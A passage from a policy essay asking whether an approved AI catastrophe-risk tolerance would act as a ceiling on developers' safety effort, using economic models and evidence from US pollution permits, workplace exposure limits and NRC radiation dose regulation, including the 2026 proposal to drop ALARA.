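The regulator could remove this motive by promising never to tighten the limit. But it would then lose its power to require more when safety gets cheaper, which is the outcome the third version of the ceiling argument predicts. Promising to tighten the limit on a schedule fixed in advance would avoid both problems, since the developer's own results would no longer affect the next limit.

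Some developers would welcome a tighter limit. Lowering it from 0.01 percent to 0.001 percent would cost $115 million a year for a developer with k at $50 million, but only $58 million for a rival with k at $25 million. The rival might publicly go below the current limit to show that every developer can meet a stricter one, because the stricter limit would cost its competitors more.

### Customers who pay for safety

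Firms also exceed standards when customers pay them to, an explanation Seema Arora and Shubhashis Gangopadhyay proposed in 1995. Customers value a cleaner product but differ in how much extra they will pay for it, so one firm can sell a cleaner version at a higher price while another serves the rest. In the one-firm model, such customers add to L. If they would pay $50 million a year more for every 0.1 percentage point of risk the developer removed, its effective L would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion and its chosen risk would fall to 0.05 percent.

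In a market like this, a minimum standard can lead even the better firm to improve, because once the weaker firm has improved, the better one has to move further ahead to justify its price. But this depends on customers being able to tell the two apart. An approval could weaken the effect by leading buyers to treat every approved model as equally safe. Publishing the assessor's estimates would strengthen it, since buyers could then see which developers were well inside the limit. Many regulated factories do better than their permits require, but we can't tell from that alone whether customers, noise or something else is the cause.

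### When two companies share the work

One company usually trains a general-purpose frontier model, and others adapt it into products such as medical assistants or customer-service chatbots. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that in this setting a limit can reduce safety even if the companies already do better than it requires and nobody's liability changes.

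Their simplest model has a developer, a specialist and a single scale of safety. The developer brings its AI model up to some safety level, and the specialist raises it further. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level, and the two companies split that revenue in shares agreed before either invests. Each company's cost grows with the square of its own contribution.

Suppose the cost and revenue coefficients are both 1 and the split is even. Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50 and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

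Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the market already delivers. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement whatever it receives from the developer. With revenue still split equally, the developer contributes nothing and collects half the revenue from a product at 0.49, which raises its profit to 0.245. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

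The fall is tiny because the requirement is close to the old level. With the same even split, any requirement above 0.375 makes the developer stop contributing, so a weaker requirement above that point reduces safety more, and one of 0.38 cuts it by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before, and the rule has no effect.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs are quadratic, such a weak requirement exists for every split that leaves both companies a share. They expect the proof to extend to steeper cost curves. They also solved nearly 50,000 numerical cases of a richer game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same perverse result just below the unregulated safety level.

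Putting requirements on both companies reverses the result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more without the rule, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

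Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. He models one provider that sells model access to several competing firms. Safety accidents cost the firms money, and the provider and the firms can both reduce accidents by buying safety training data. Each firm tops up the provider's work to a level that suits its own business. A legal minimum on the firms changes nothing if it is at or below that level. A higher minimum makes the firms invest more and never makes the provider invest less, although a very strict one could lead firms to stop using the model. A minimum on the provider does not reduce combined investment either.

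Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences in the equations account for most of the disagreement.

The first concerns what a downstream company does when the developer skimps. Laufer's specialist adds a fixed amount, 0.25 in the example, to whatever it receives. Without a rule, a developer that contributed nothing would share the revenue of a product at only 0.25, and the prospect of that loss keeps it investing. A requirement of 0.49 removes that incentive. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety data costs the same but is worth less the safer the model already is, so a firm buys data until it reaches a fixed total. A provider that skimps can therefore count on the firms to fill the gap even without regulation, and a weak minimum gives it no additional assurance.

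The two models also differ in when payment is agreed. In Laufer's model, the companies agree on their shares first, so a developer that cuts its effort leaves the specialist to bear the whole cost. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. If the provider does less safety work, a firm that has to do more itself gains less from the AI model and will pay less for it, so the provider bears part of the cost. That is why a minimum above the market level does not lead the provider to cut back.

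Tsoy's result offers little reassurance about catastrophes because he explicitly excludes them. He studies smaller failures, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. His approximations require the cost of poor safety to be small compared with the firms' business, and he assumes perfect enforcement. Both papers also assume that a downstream firm can make up for the developer's neglect if it spends enough. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can do little about a base model that could help someone build a weapon.

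The backfiring result is a limited guide to approved tolerances because it arises when a rule applies only to companies that adapt a model. The European and American rules now in force or on the way apply mainly to companies that train the most capable models. A government could still recreate the problem by approving a risk level for each use, such as medical advice, without regulating the underlying model.

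Tsoy's treatment of liability complicates the one-firm model, in which a higher L always means lower risk. If a government divides existing liability between the provider and the firms, safety investment does not change, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. New liability raises investment when safety spending can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly shrinks the business, and safety investment falls too. A developer that does not know how to prevent a kind of catastrophe might likewise respond to a larger L by selling less and spending less on safety.

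## Whether factories stop at their pollution limits

Pollution law has produced a long record of what companies do once they have met an approved level. Under the US Clean Water Act, a plant that pipes waste into a river needs a permit that limits how much of each main pollutant it may release. Each limit is based on either a national guideline for the industry or the condition of the river, whichever is stricter. Large plants measure their own discharges and report them every month, so researchers can see how close each plant runs to its limit and what it does after a regulator issues a fine. Because plants can measure their waste, these limits are much easier to check than a limit on the probability of AI catastrophe.

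### How far below their permits plants run

Paper mills show no sign of clustering just below their pollution limits. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) tracked suspended solids and biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the amount of oxygen that waste takes out of the water as it decays, at 251 large US mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. The average mill released 38 percent of the BOD its permit allowed and 31 percent of the solids. Only one monthly report in ten showed BOD above 75 percent of the limit, and about 1 percent of mills broke a limit in an average month.

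Other plants also discharge well below their limits on average. In a workshop paper, the economists Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz found that average BOD at 2,530 plants from 1992 to 1999 was 40 percent of the permitted concentration (*Beyond Compliance*, US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2001). Dietrich Earnhart used data from 508 large chemical plants between 1995 and 2001 and found that average discharges of both BOD and solids were less than a third of the limit (*Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions*, EPA, 2004).

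These averages make industry look somewhat better than it is. Nearly nine in ten of the plants that Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz studied were sewage works, mostly publicly owned, and a public utility has less reason than a company to save money by polluting up to its limit. The two economists also saw less over-compliance for pollutants other than BOD and solids, though they had too little data to analyze it. Counting all pollutants, the chemical plants that Earnhart studied exceeded at least one limit in about a fifth of months.

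Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz cite an estimate that each further ton of BOD removed cost the paper industry about $13,000 in 1992, so mills far below their limits were apparently paying for the extra reduction. Another possible explanation is that treatment equipment comes in large steps, so a plant must either break its limit or go well below it. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz thought the evidence for this was weak, because most of the discharge records they examined show a gradual decline instead of sudden drops.

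### Why plants leave a margin

Plant managers and regulators usually explain the margin by pointing to accidents and bad weather. Mills treat their waste, often in outdoor basins, with microorganisms that respond to temperature, acidity and light, so discharges can jump unintentionally. Managers therefore aim below the limit, as the developer with the noisy assessor did in the earlier example. In Shimshack and Ward's data, about half of all BOD violations came from mills that normally released less than half their limit.

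Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz tested this explanation on 952 sewage works with a limit of 30 milligrams per liter and found that plants with more erratic discharges ran further below the limit. When the standard deviation of a plant's discharges (measured in logarithms) was 0.1 higher, its typical discharge was about 9 percent lower. The difference was roughly half as large among plants with a limit of 45 milligrams and absent among those with a limit of 20, which Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz could not explain. Even in the group where the link was strongest, variability and plant size together accounted for only 9 percent of the differences between plants.

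Randomness therefore explains part of the margin. Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, a progress report on EPA-funded research, estimated how much 764 plants would pollute if their discharges were perfectly steady. He excluded plants whose discharges had shifted abruptly, since the effects of new equipment or new management could look like randomness. The remaining plants would still have polluted at only about 60 percent of their limits. If real plants pollute at 30 to 40 percent, leaving room for bad months accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the gap between their discharges and their limits, and other causes account for the rest. The typical plant had less than a 1 percent predicted chance of violating its limit. Bandyopadhyay, in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, a later article with similar data, also concludes that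 plants over-comply even after allowing for a safety margin.

Horowitz thought the main cause of the remainder was pressure from local communities. Plants in richer places were less likely to violate their limits, though his estimate of the effect was imprecise. He also suggested that managers might not know how far below the limit they were, because noisy readings hide it. But between 10 and 25 percent of the plants in his sample did not over-comply at all, and small plants in poorer communities were more likely to break their limits.

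He also asked, but did not answer, whether managers who want to convince the neighbors that they are doing a good job point to the permit as the standard to beat. If they do, the approved level helps a community press for more, because people can compare the plant's pollution with it. A developer could likewise use an approved AI risk level to advertise a result ten times better than required. It could also say only that the government has accepted its risk, and the water data don't show which is more likely.

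Wayne Gray, an economist who commented on the papers at the 2001 workshop, offered a different reason for the margin. Pollution equipment lasts for decades, and experience suggests that rules get stricter, so a plant may build for the limit it expects in ten years. The plant may also want room to expand. Gray's plants expect the limit to fall whatever they do, unlike the developer in the earlier example, which ran more risk to avoid a tighter rule.

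Horowitz's findings also complicate the case for tradable pollution permits. Plants could sell unused allowances in good months and buy more in bad ones, so they would no longer need to keep a margin below their limits. He expected total pollution to rise substantially as plants used or sold the allowances they had previously left unused. A charge on every unit of pollution would not have this effect, because it creates no allowances to sell.

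### What plants do when enforcement changes

Shimshack and Ward asked whether the threat of punishment affects the margin by which paper mills stay under their limits. State regulators rarely fined mills for breaking these limits, issuing only 39 fines across 13 states in the whole period, with a median of $9,000. When one mill is fined, the others in that state learn that the regulator is willing to act, so the researchers looked at those other mills over the following twelve months.

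Discharges fell by about 2.4 percentage points of the permitted amount, a drop of roughly 6 percent for BOD and 8 percent for solids. They fell across the whole distribution, not just among mills near the limit. At the 25th percentile, where a mill released 17 percent of its permitted BOD, discharges fell by 2.6 points, and at the 90th percentile they fell by 4.1. Most of the total reduction came from mills that were already obeying the law.

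The estimate compares each mill with itself over time and controls for season, nationwide changes from year to year, and each mill's own trend. When Shimshack and Ward shuffled the fines at random among mills, the effect disappeared. They also found that mills with a higher risk of accidentally exceeding their BOD limits responded more strongly. Discharges of solids also fell, probably because the same treatment removes both pollutants. The estimate is weakened by the small number of fines and by the fact that regulators did not hand them out at random.

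Earnhart concluded that inspections and penalties had mixed results in the chemical industry. A plant's BOD discharges fell after federal inspectors visited it, but visits from state inspectors had no detectable effect. Among penalties against other plants, larger civil penalties were associated with lower discharges, but more frequent administrative penalties were associated with higher ones.

The margin below the limit can also shrink. Chakraborti (2020) examined 264 large municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia between 1990 and 2010, a period when monitoring of the surrounding water dropped by 70 percent. Compared with a control group, the affected plants raised their BOD discharges relative to their limits by 18 to 39 percent. A plant that had been at 40 percent of its limit would have moved to between 47 and 56 percent, still well within the law. The plants used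 up part of their margin even though their permit requirements had not changed.

These results count against the simple prediction that firms reduce a harm to the approved level and stop, but a limit could still act as a ceiling in a subtler way. Part of the margin below the limit is insurance against fines, and that part lasts only while plants expect somebody to notice and punish a breach. Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain why average discharges stay so low, but they attribute year-to-year changes to ordinary economic incentives. An approved AI risk tolerance with weak enforcement would give developers little reason to keep such a margin.

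### Air quality above and below the national standard

The EPA sets national standards for the concentration of each main pollutant in outdoor air. If a single monitor in a county exceeds the standard, the EPA can declare the whole county in "non-attainment". The county then needs a plan for returning to the standard. A county that fails to correct a deficiency within 18 months can lose federal highway money or face a rule that new factories must offset their emissions, and six months later it can face both.

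Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009), in *Measuring the Effects of the Clean Air Act Amendments on Ambient PM10*, asked where this pressure reduces pollution. They used readings from 1990 to 2005 of PM10, particles smaller than 10 microns, for which the standard was a yearly average of 50 micrograms per cubic meter. Across all monitors in non-attainment counties, the designation had no detectable effect. At monitors that had exceeded the standard the year before, PM10 fell by 7 to 9 micrograms, or 11 to 14 percent, after allowing for weather, income and each monitor's own trend, but the designation brought no extra reduction at the other monitors in those counties.

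Readings at dirty monitors fell about as much in counties that the EPA had not designated as non-attainment (8.1 micrograms) as in counties that it had (7.6 micrograms). Auffhammer and colleagues attribute the drop in undesignated counties to local officials trying to avoid a designation, who worked on the monitors that could get the county into trouble and spent little on the rest. *The City-Level Effects of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe 2011), which studied California in the 1990s, again found no significant effect from a county's status, but found a 6 percent reduction from non-attainment at the city level.

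The drop at dirty monitors is probably somewhat overstated. A monitor that read unusually high last year would tend to read lower this year even if nobody acted, and a typical monitor varied by about 3.6 micrograms from year to year. This would also help explain why the drop was so similar in both kinds of county. It is less clear that effort stopped sharply at 50. When the researchers moved the cutoff up and down, the estimated reduction grew steadily with the level of pollution. But a low cutoff also includes the very dirty monitors, so we can't tell from this how much officials did at monitors just below the standard.

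Extra effort therefore went mainly to places above the line, as the ceiling argument predicts for a regulator. Yet air below the line did not get worse on average, because something other than the designations was improving the air everywhere. From 1988 to 2005, mean concentrations fell by about 10 micrograms in counties that always met the standard, roughly the same as in counties that had failed it at some point. When the designations took effect, clean monitors in non-attainment counties followed almost the same path as monitors in clean counties.

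### Rules against letting clean air worsen

Clean areas also had legal protection, although the first regulations under the Clean Air Act of 1970 did not provide it. Those regulations required states to meet the national standards and stay within them, so a state with very clean air could let it deteriorate to the level of the standard. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, told Congress he believed he had no power to reject a state's plan for allowing this.

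The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the EPA. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), a federal district court in Washington held that the agency could not approve state plans that allowed significant deterioration of air already cleaner than the standard. The judge cited the Act's stated purpose, "to protect and enhance" the nation's air quality. An appeals court agreed, and in 1973 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the ruling in place. The EPA issued rules to carry out the ruling in 1974, and Congress added a fuller version to the Act in 1977 under the name "prevention of significant deterioration".

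The 1977 scheme gives each clean area a baseline, which is the concentration of a pollutant when the first large plant there applies for a permit under the scheme. Pollution may then rise by a fixed amount, called an increment, but never above the national standard. The increment depends on the area's class. The table shows the permitted rise in the yearly average for two pollutants, in micrograms per cubic meter. In 1993 the EPA replaced the original particle increments, which also covered larger particles, with these PM10 figures.

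| Area | Sulfur dioxide | PM10 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I: large national parks and wilderness areas | 2 | 4 |
| Class II: most other clean areas | 20 | 17 |
| Class III: areas where a state allows more industrial growth | 40 | 34 |
| National standard in the 1990s, for comparison | 80 | 50 |

A Class II area with a PM10 baseline of 20 can rise by an increment of 17, which gives it a ceiling of 37, below the national standard of 50. An area with a baseline of 40 can rise only to 50, because it reaches the national standard before using up its increment. A company that wants to build a large plant has to show, usually with a computer model, that its emissions and other growth since the baseline will fit within the increment. A regulator who approved a risk tolerance for AI could likewise measure each developer's allowance from its starting point.

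A large new plant also has to install the "best available control technology", which the permitting authority chooses case by case after considering cost and energy use. The plant must do this even if it would use only a small part of the increment. The requirement resembles ALARP, but it applies only to new plants and major changes to old ones.

The scheme slows deterioration but still allows it. The first area in the example could nearly double its pollution. Growth in emissions from small sources before the first permit application becomes part of the baseline. After the baseline is set, new emissions from small sources count against the increment, but most of these sources never go through the federal review.

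The increments allowed PM10 concentrations in clean areas to rise by as much as 17 micrograms, but concentrations there fell by about 10 on average. This is consistent with the rules having held, although the average could hide counties that got worse. The fall is weak evidence that the permit scheme caused the improvement, because new factories are a small part of the particle problem. Auffhammer and colleagues cite an estimate that industrial sites produced 6 percent of the particles released directly into California's air in 2000, while dust, farming, construction and similar sources produced 74 percent. These figures exclude gases that later turn into particles, which add a great deal more. Regulations on other sources could have produced the same decline without the permit scheme.

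### Which version of the argument fits

Most plants in the water data discharge less than half of what their limits allow, which is evidence against the claim that firms stop cutting pollution at the approved level. The claim fits the air data better if it is about regulators rather than firms. Local officials concentrated on the monitors with readings above the standard, and places with readings below it got no additional help from the designation.

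Plants drifted towards their limits only under certain conditions. The plants Chakraborti studied moved closer to their limits when monitoring collapsed, and the mills Shimshack and Ward studied moved further below theirs when a regulator imposed a fine. Neither study observed plants before and after a government first approved a limit, so neither shows whether approval itself would cause drift. They do suggest that a margin is unlikely to last if monitoring stops.

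The evidence most clearly supports the version in which the regulator loses its grounds for asking for more. Ruckelshaus believed he had no authority to protect air that was already cleaner than the national standard, and without the lawsuit states could have let pollution rise to that standard. The court held that the Act's purpose clause required more, and Congress then gave the EPA specific numbers and a technology requirement to enforce. The Clean Water Act left less room for this mistake. Jon Silberman, an EPA enforcement lawyer, observed at the 2001 workshop that the policy behind that law calls for zero pollution, so a permit never amounted to a finding that the remaining waste was acceptable. McConnell and Chakraborti (2012), in *Does Ambient Water Quality Affect the Stringency of Regulations?*, also found evidence that plants' limits responded to local water quality, so a plant that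 met its permit could not assume that the regulator would ask for nothing more.

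## Whether employers stop at workplace exposure limits

Workplace law, unlike the pollution data, allows a comparison between exposure limits with and without a duty to go below them. For most chemicals, a US employer that meets the limit has no specific duty to go lower. For radiation, the law has also required employers to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limit. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, proposed to abolish the ALARA duty and keep the limit.

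### Chemical limits that stopped moving

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a substance US workers may breathe, usually as an average over an eight-hour shift. It adopted several hundred of these permissible exposure limits in 1971, most of them from a 1968 list by an association of industrial hygienists. In 1989 it tried to update the list with one rule that lowered 212 limits and added 164. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance separately, that the old limit left workers at significant risk and that industry could meet the new one. OSHA has since replaced limits one at a time, and it says on its website that many of the rest are outdated and inadequate.

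The list froze because OSHA could not make its legal case quickly enough. Only measurements can show whether employers also stopped reducing exposure. Elaine Symanski, Lawrence Kupper and Stephen Rappaport assembled several hundred sets of measurements from many industries and countries in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Long-Term Trends in Occupational Exposure* (1998). Most showed a decline, typically of 4 to 14 percent a year. At 8 percent a year, exposure halves in a little over eight years. Employers that measure exposure and let researchers publish the results are probably better than average at controlling it, so the typical workplace may have improved more slowly.

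US data on individual substances vary widely. The limits on silica dust, which scars the lungs, stayed the same from 1971 to 2016, and throughout that time a substantial minority of the samples OSHA's inspectors took were above them. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces with complaints, so the samples overstate the problem, but many employers clearly had not reduced exposure even to the limit. *Trends in Occupational Lead Exposure Since the 1978 OSHA Lead Standard* (Okun and colleagues, 2004) reports that lead exposure in general industry fell several-fold between 1979 and 1997. But OSHA had tightened the lead limit in 1978, so the fall shows how exposure changes after a limit is tightened.

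The limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, comes closest to acting as a ceiling on safety effort. It was 500 parts per million until 1974, when doctors linked a rare liver cancer to work in vinyl chloride plants and OSHA cut the limit to 1. Manufacturers predicted that plants would close, but most complied within a couple of years, at a small fraction of the cost they had forecast. They had already been running well below 500, so they had not stopped at the limit, but they had left cheap reductions unmade while it stood. In terms of the one-firm model, their own expected loss was small until the cancers came to light.

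OSHA's newer standards give employers a financial reason to keep exposure below the limit. Most contain an "action level", often half the limit, above which an employer must keep measuring the air and pay for medical checks. Some companies have also asked for stricter limits. In 2012 Materion, the main US producer of beryllium, joined the United Steelworkers union in proposing that OSHA cut the beryllium limit to a tenth of its 1971 level, and OSHA did so in 2017.

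OSHA can still sometimes require employers to do more than meet an outdated exposure limit. The law that created the agency also gives employers a general duty to protect workers from recognized hazards. A federal appeals court held in 1987, in a case about solvent vapors at a General Dynamics tank plant, that an employer that knows a limit is inadequate cannot rely on having met it. But OSHA must then prove the hazard, the employer's knowledge and a feasible remedy in each case, which is much harder than showing that exposure exceeded a limit. The third version of the ceiling argument, in which the regulator loses its grounds for asking for more, is therefore only partly true of chemicals, because OSHA still has those grounds but they are hard to use.

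### Coal dust samples that looked too clean

All of this assumes that employers measure exposure honestly. From the end of 1972, US law limited dust in the air that coal miners breathed to 2 milligrams per cubic meter. Mine operators took their own samples, normally five every two months from the dustiest job in each working section, and sent them to the government, which averaged the results.

Leslie Boden and Morris Gold examined these reports in *The Accuracy of Self-Reported Regulatory Data* (1984). They found more readings of 0.1 or 0.2 milligrams than a working coal face would plausibly produce. An operator could get such a reading by leaving the sampler in clean air or running it for only part of a shift. Because the government judged the average, a couple of false readings could hide a serious problem. For example, three accurate samples at 2.8 and two false ones at 0.1 average 1.72,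 which was legal.

Anyone who looks for a ceiling effect by checking whether reported values cluster just inside a limit could mistake the false reports in this case for generous over-compliance, because those reports fell far below the limit. Boden and Gold could identify them only because they knew roughly how dust levels vary in a real mine. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how honest estimates of AI catastrophe risk should be distributed.

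Statistics alone cannot prove that a given operator cheated, but prosecutors later obtained direct evidence. Peabody, then the largest US coal company, pleaded guilty in 1991 to tampering with dust samples and paid a $500,000 fine. Disease rates also cast doubt on the reported dust levels, which had met the limit in most mines for decades. By 2017 about one in five veteran underground miners in central Appalachia had black lung. Silica probably caused part of the increase, because miners were cutting more rock to reach thinner seams. In 2014 the government tightened the limit to 1.5 milligrams, effective in 2016, and began requiring monitors that record dust continuously.

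### Why Britain gave up its two-tier limits

Britain once used the two kinds of rule at the same time. Under regulations that took effect in 1989, some substances had an "occupational exposure standard", a level at which the authorities saw no sign of harm to workers who breathed the substance every day. An employer that met the standard had controlled the exposure adequately and did not have to reduce it further. Other substances, such as those that cause cancer or asthma, had a "maximum exposure limit". An employer had to stay under it and also reduce exposure as far as was reasonably practicable.

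The standard was an approved tolerance, and employers had no duty to reduce exposure below it. The maximum limit came close to requiring exposure as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Comparing measured exposures under the two might have been a good test of the ceiling argument, but the authorities reformed the system for other reasons. They had come to doubt that many of the supposedly safe levels were safe, and the legal difference between the two types of limit had confused employers.

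Michael Topping, Caroline Williams and John Devine documented part of the confusion about exposure limits in *Industry's Perception and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits* (1998), which drew on interviews with firms that used chemicals and with trade union safety representatives. Few of the firms really understood the limits. Most decided how to protect workers based on what their suppliers told them and their own experience.

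A firm that does not know an exposure limit cannot deliberately stop at it. The survey is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the ceiling argument for small chemical users, but it also means that the limits gave little protection at these firms. Neither finding carries over easily to frontier AI, where a few large companies with specialist staff would know any official tolerance exactly.

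In 2005 Britain replaced its two types of exposure limit with a single "workplace exposure limit" and a set of principles of good practice. The principles require controls in proportion to the health risk, so meeting the limit alone no longer satisfies the law for any substance. Employers must still reduce exposure to substances that cause cancer or asthma as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Fifty years of radiation doses

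The NRC limits a radiation worker's dose to 5 rem a year. A whole-body CT scan delivers about 1 rem. Regulators introduced what became ALARA in 1971 as advice that companies "should" follow, then made it a binding duty in a 1991 rule revision that took full effect in 1994. The comparison below uses rounded figures from the NRC's annual exposure reports. Collective dose is the sum of all workers' doses, in person-rem, and the averages count only workers who received a measurable dose.

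| Year | Reactors | Collective dose | Collective dose per reactor | Average worker's dose (rem) | Share of 5-rem limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 24 | 14,000 | 580 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 1983 | 75 | 56,500 | 750 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 1994 | 109 | 21,700 | 200 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 2000 | 104 | 12,700 | 120 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 2010 | 104 | 8,600 | 80 | 0.1 | 2% |

The average worker's dose was never near the limit and fell steadily further below it. This is the opposite of a ceiling effect, and defenders of ALARA credit the principle for it. The dates complicate their case, because collective dose per reactor rose during ALARA's first decade as an advisory principle. It then fell by about 550 person-rem between 1983 and 1994, and by only 120 more in the sixteen years after ALARA became binding. Plants knew from the mid-1980s that a binding duty was likely, and inspectors pressed them on ALARA before then,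 so the principle may have contributed to the early fall. But the legal change itself cannot explain most of the decline.

Part of the decline in doses is a return from an unusual peak. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to every plant, and workers had to make many of them in radioactive areas. Doses fell once that work was finished. After the accident, the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compared plants on collective dose and whose ratings affected their insurance premiums.

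Plant owners also had a commercial motive to reduce dose. Workers receive most of their dose while a reactor is shut down for refueling and repairs, and each day of shutdown can cost the owner a great deal in lost electricity sales. Between 1990 and 2000, US plants cut the average refueling shutdown by more than half, from more than 100 days to about 44. Collective dose per reactor fell by a little over 60 percent over the same period. If dose were proportional to days shut down, the commercial motive would account for nearly all of the fall. That is an upper bound, because a larger crew that does the same job faster may receive the same total dose. Lower doses also helped to shorten shutdowns, because people can work faster where there is less radiation, so a plant owner could invest in cleaner water chemistry either to protect workers or to save time.

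No one can therefore reliably quantify ALARA's contribution. The record does show that doses did not rise towards a loose limit while ALARA, peer comparison and the cost of lost power were all pushing them down. The NRC's proposal would remove ALARA from those three pressures.

### The 2026 proposal to end ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the model of radiation risk behind it. That model, known as linear no-threshold, assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest levels, so no dose is entirely safe. The NRC kept a linear model because it found no agreed alternative. It also cited an analysis concluding that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers. For that reason it rejected a pure "go/no-go" system, in which a company only has to show that it is under the limit.

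The NRC objects to how companies and inspectors apply ALARA. It argues that nobody can say when a company has done enough, that enforcement can be inconsistent, and that companies have come to treat any available reduction as compulsory. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that Chairman Ho Nieh compared the rule to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour where drivers must also go "as slow as reasonably achievable". US drivers generally must go slower than the posted limit when conditions make it unsafe, which weakens his comparison. In 2021, however, the NRC defended ALARA against a petition to abolish it, saying that a company complied by taking reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

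The NRC (2026) adds in a press release that ALARA can impose costs "without a measurable safety benefit". Measurability is a poor test here because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so even a real increase from small doses would be undetectable. The problem would be worse for frontier AI, where no record would show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe had fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 percent.

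The replacement is a "graded approach", in which a company must take stronger precautions as doses pass set levels on the way to the limit. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes the NRC's examples, in which an expected dose of 0.1 rem a year might require radiation training, 0.5 rem individual monitoring, and 5 rem a formal extension of the limit. Between these levels, a company could forgo a protective measure and accept the dose if the benefit did not justify the cost. Extensions would let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year, as long as the total over five years stayed within 25 rem.

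The changes for the public are larger in proportion. The limit stays at 100 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year, but operators would not have to analyze public doses under 25. The limit on radioactive releases to the air would rise from 10 millirem to 25. The NRC estimates that this would raise the lifetime risk of fatal cancer for someone exposed at the limit from about 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. A plant that exceeded 25 could propose its own higher limit, below 100, if it showed that corrective action would cost too much. According to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, plants now aim to keep doses from wastewater at or below 3 millirem, an objective that would also disappear.

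The part of the proposal most relevant to the ceiling argument concerns "optimization", the international name for the ALARA principle. The NRC would treat compliance with its rules as evidence that a company had optimized its doses, so an inspector who thought a further reduction cheap and worthwhile would have little legal basis for requiring it. This is the third version of the argument written into regulation, although here the regulator would be deliberately giving up its grounds for requiring more. The proposal leaves companies free to do more than it requires.

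### What people expect to happen to doses

Supporters say doses will stay low because high ones are expensive. For *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, McDermott (2026) asked the NRC about doses creeping up. The agency replied that work in more radioactive areas costs more and takes longer, since plants must restrict access and survey the area more often. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told her that companies were not going to "let everything run up to the limits".

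The proposal contains some evidence for this view. The NRC reports that the amounts companies will pay to avoid a given dose vary widely and generally far exceed the agency's official value for avoiding it. A company that only wanted to satisfy the letter of ALARA could have spent less. But the NRC attributes this spending partly to the threat of enforcement, and if the NRC is right, spending should fall if the threat is removed.

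Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, told Michigan Public that ending ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," would remove companies' incentive to maintain practices that protected workers and the public. The group's statement *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) predicts that companies may save money on shielding. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, welcomes a fixed number because "reasonable" means different things to different people. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, largely supports the NRC's reasoning about the science but doubts that public doses will stay so low without pressure from the regulator.

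The NRC expects its rule to save the industry $9.53 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about ALARA. In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), critics at the Environmental Protection Network divide that by more than 17,000 licenses and get about $560 each. If companies were spending heavily on pointless dose reductions and would stop under the rule, the savings should be much larger. The small figure suggests that the NRC expects most companies to carry on as before, or that ALARA was never as costly as the NRC says. Bahadori told Nuclear News that even a slight rise in doses could wipe out the savings, because workers might demand higher pay. According to the network, the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure of workers and the public among the rule's effects, with health consequences "of unknown magnitude"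 that it expects to be minimal.

The legal limit is also out of date, partly because of ALARA. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends an average of 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC kept its limit at 5, partly because a change would cost money and most US workers, thanks to ALARA, already received less than 2. Without ALARA, only the looser limit would protect workers. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American that a worker who received 5 rem every year of a career would face an added lifetime cancer risk of about 20 percent. OSHA regards a risk of one death per 1,000 workers as significant. Kathryn Higley, president of the council that advises the US government on radiation, told McDermott that the country may need to adopt the international figure if it drops ALARA.

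### What the dose data could show

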